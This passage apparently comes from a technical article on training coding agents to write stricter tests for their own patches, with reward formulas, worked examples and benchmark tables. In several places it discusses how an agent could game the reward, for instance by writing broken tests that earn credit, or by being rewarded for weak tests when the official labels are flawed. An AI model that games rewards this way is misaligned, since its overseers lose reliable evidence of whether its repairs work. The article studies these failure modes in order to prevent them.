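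Differential verification worked better. The agent writes a script that reproduces the failure, and a control program runs it twice, once with the patch and once with the patch removed. The result determines the patch's score:

| With the patch | Without the patch | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Fails | 1.0, or 1.2 if the project's tests also pass and the script runs the edited lines |
| Passes | No clear result | 0.3 |
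| Passes | Passes | 0 |

A script that passes both times has not reproduced the failure, so the agent tries another location in the code. It stops searching once a patch scores at least 1.0, and it has no access to the hidden tests.

This procedure resolved 52.8% of the tasks, compared with 46.8% when the agent simply made eight attempts, and took about half as many steps. Without the second run, which checked that the script could fail, it resolved 47.4%, so most of the improvement in tasks resolved came from that check.

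The script can still be too weak. If it tries only `-2`, the incomplete `find` patch scores at least 1.0 and the search stops.

### Training against wrong patches

To teach agents to write stricter tests, Mohsin and colleagues trained the same model on 230 of the 500 tasks and kept the other 270 for evaluation. The model first imitated recorded runs, with more weight on runs that found correct repairs, explored widely and took fewer steps. Then, during reinforcement learning, one agent wrote both the patch and the test, unlike in ExecCritic. Because the agent could make the same mistake in both, the training program also ran the test on other patches.

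Some of these were other attempts at the same task. The rest were altered versions of the agent's own patch, which programmers call mutants. Fixed rules and a separate model, Claude Opus 4.8, created the mutants by changing details such as a boundary, a value or the order in which the code runs. The program kept only the patches that failed the official tests. It produced eight wrong variants of one real Matplotlib fix that changed 11 lines, and the agent's final test caught all eight.

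A test gets credit for catching a wrong patch only if one of its assertions fails. A crash doesn't count, since otherwise the agent could earn a reward by writing a broken test. If the test misses some variants, the agent sees them and can revise its patch or its test, up to three times.

Apart from some smaller adjustments, the reward is:

> reward = 3 × correct patch + test score + 0.4 × edit placement + 0.2 × reproducing the failure first
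>
> test score = wrong patches caught ÷ all wrong patches + 0.5 if the test catches them all − penalty

The first term is 3 if the patch passes the official tests and 0 otherwise. The edit and reproduction scores range from 0 to 1 and count only if the patch is correct or the test score is above zero. The penalty is 0.5 if the test accepts the agent's wrong patch and 0.25 if it rejects the agent's correct patch.

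Take the agent that repairs only the minus sign in `find`. Suppose the training program has eight other wrong patches, of which six mishandle only `-n` and two mishandle only `+n`. A test that tries only `-2` catches six of the eight, which is worth 0.75. It also accepts the agent's own wrong patch, so the test score falls to 0.25. With full marks for edit placement and reproduction, the total is 0 + 0.25 + 0.4 + 0.2, or 0.85. The table compares this with other combinations, using the same eight wrong patches:

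| Agent's patch | Agent's test | Correct patch | Test score | Edit and reproduction | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minus sign only | `-2` | 0 | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.85 |
| Minus sign only | `-2` and `+2` | 0 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 2.10 |
| Correct | `-2` | 3 | 0.75 | 0.6 | 4.35 |
| Correct | `-2` and `+2` | 3 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 5.10 |

An agent that writes a wrong patch gets more than twice as much reward if its test shows the patch is wrong. But a correct patch always gets more reward than a wrong one, so the agent can't do well by writing good tests and neglecting the repair.

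The training also gives extra credit to the assertions that catch wrong patches. Each wrong patch is worth one unit, which the program divides equally among the assertions that catch it. (The real calculation can give some kinds of fault more weight.) Suppose the agent's test has two assertions that check `-2` and one that checks `+2`. The first two share the credit for six wrong patches and get 3 units each. The third gets 2 units for the two patches that only it catches. The second check of `-2` adds nothing to the total and halves the credit of the first. The program scales the units to add up to 1 and uses them to reinforce the text of those assertions. It does this only if the attempt did better than its group's average and either the patch was correct or the test caught every wrong patch.

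*MIST-RL* (2026) and *Ockhamareto* (2026) train models to write unit tests, which check individual functions. *MIST-RL* rewards a test only for catching variants that earlier tests missed, and *Ockhamareto* credits each test for the extra variants it catches.

### What the reward for tests added

The next table shows results on the 270 tasks not used in training. Pass@1 is the share of tasks the agent solved in one attempt, and pass@8 is the share it solved at least once in eight attempts. Precision is the share of correct patches among those the agent's tests accepted.

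| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Correct patch chosen from eight attempts | Precision | Wrong patches accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.9% | 46.7% | 33.5% | 23.5% | 30.0% |
| Imitation | 35.2% | 51.1% | 38.5% | 26.8% | 27.0% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 43.0% | 60.7% | 50.5% | 41.7% | 12.6% |

A precision of 41.7% means that most of the patches the tests accepted were still wrong, partly because the evaluation set had about eight wrong patches for every correct one, judging by the researchers' other figures. The ratio introduced earlier, the share of correct patches that pass divided by the share of wrong patches that pass, does not depend on this mix. It rose from 68% ÷ 30%, or 2.3, for the untrained agent to 80% ÷ 12.6%, or 6.3, after both stages of training, so a pass became much better evidence that a patch was correct.

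Some of the improvement would have happened without any reward for tests. Mohsin and colleagues trained the same starting model with different rewards, using the same tasks and number of attempts:

| Reward | Pass@1 | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| None (after imitation) | 35.2% | 26.8% |
| Correct patch only | 39.6% | 28.5% |
| Correct patch and test score | 40.7% | 38.4% |
| Correct patch, test score and credit per assertion | 43.0% | 41.7% |
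| The same, with the credit shuffled among assertions | 40.0% | 31.5% |

Rewarding only correct patches produced more than half of the gain in pass@1 but very little of the gain in precision. The remaining 3.4 points of pass@1 amount to about nine tasks, so chance may account for some of them. The improvement in the tests is much clearer, and it depended on crediting the right assertions, since shuffling the same amount of credit removed most of the gain in precision.

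Before training, the agent's median test had no assertions, much like the print-heavy tests that Chen and colleagues found. After training, the median test was shorter but had 11 assertions. When the researchers used the trained agent's tests to check the untrained agent's patches, the share of tasks resolved rose from 31.9% to 36.5%.

### New projects and unfamiliar mistakes

Reinforcement learning raised pass@1 by 7.7 points on new tasks from projects in the training data and by 7.8 points on tasks from other projects. But Mohsin and colleagues had examined all 500 tasks while developing the method, so other benchmarks test it more fairly. Each cell below gives the result after imitation, then after reinforcement learning.

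| Benchmark | Pass@1 | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-PolyBench | 24.2% → 31.8% | 17.5% → 26.8% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 15.7% → 20.2% | 21.0% → 24.7% |
| DeepSWE | 0% → 0% | 23.1% → 38.6% |

On DeepSWE, the agent did not fully solve any of the 113 tasks at any stage, even in eight attempts. Its tests got better at judging partial progress (the researchers' definition of precision on this benchmark), but this was no use because the agent never wrote a correct patch.

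The tests were also less reliable on unfamiliar kinds of mistake:

| Source of the wrong patches | Rejected after imitation | Rejected after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Rules used in training | 80% | 91% |
| Rules not used in training | 73% | 84% |
| Variants by a model not used in training | 68% | 79% |
| Real failed repairs by other systems | 62% | 74% |

Training improved the tests by 11 or 12 points on every source, so the agent learned more than how to recognise one kind of artificial bug. But its tests still accepted about a quarter of the real failed repairs, which matter most in practice.

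The tests also rejected 22% of correct patches that differed from the reference patch. In a side experiment, Mohsin and colleagues changed the credit to penalise each assertion that rejected such patches. The tests then rejected 16% of them and caught slightly more wrong patches.

### What counts as a wrong patch

Both systems need answers during training that an agent would not have on a new issue. ExecCritic uses reference patches and official tests to score the test agent's work, and Mohsin and colleagues use official tests to decide which patches are wrong. When Tao and colleagues replaced the official feedback in the repair agent's training with feedback from generated tests, the full system resolved 70.9% of the tasks instead of 72.6%. Once trained, the agents don't need the answers, but developers can train them only on tasks that someone has already solved and written tests for.

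The official tests also define what "correct" means. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* points out that when a benchmark takes its labels from official tests, a wrong patch that those tests accept can end up among the correct ones. A training reward can then favour the weaker test. Suppose the official tests for `find` try only `-2`. The two patches that ignore the plus sign now count as correct, which gives six correct patches and two wrong ones:

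| What the agent's test checks | "Correct" patches accepted | "Wrong" patches rejected | Balanced accuracy | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `-2` | 6 of 6 | 2 of 2 | 1 | 1.0 |
| `-2` and `+2` | 4 of 6 | 2 of 2 | 0.83 | 0.5 |

The better test gets half the reward. Official tests that require unstated details, like the wording of the pandas warning, cause a similar problem. In a *SWEPatchTest* task about the web server Caddy, the official tests check the order of a list of network addresses, though the issue doesn't specify an order. A test that ignores the order could therefore lose reward. Neither problem shows up in the published scores, because they also depend on official tests.

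Even with perfect labels, a test that catches every known wrong patch may miss others. If a test catches all of *M* wrong patches drawn at random from one source, Mohsin and colleagues calculate with 95% confidence that the share it would miss from the same source is at most:

> 1 − 0.05^(1/*M*)

The limit is 8.9% for 32 patches and 4.6% for 64. But the calculation doesn't apply to mistakes from other sources. If all 64 wrong patches for `find` mishandled the minus sign, a test using only `-2` could catch them all and still accept the patch that ignores the plus sign.
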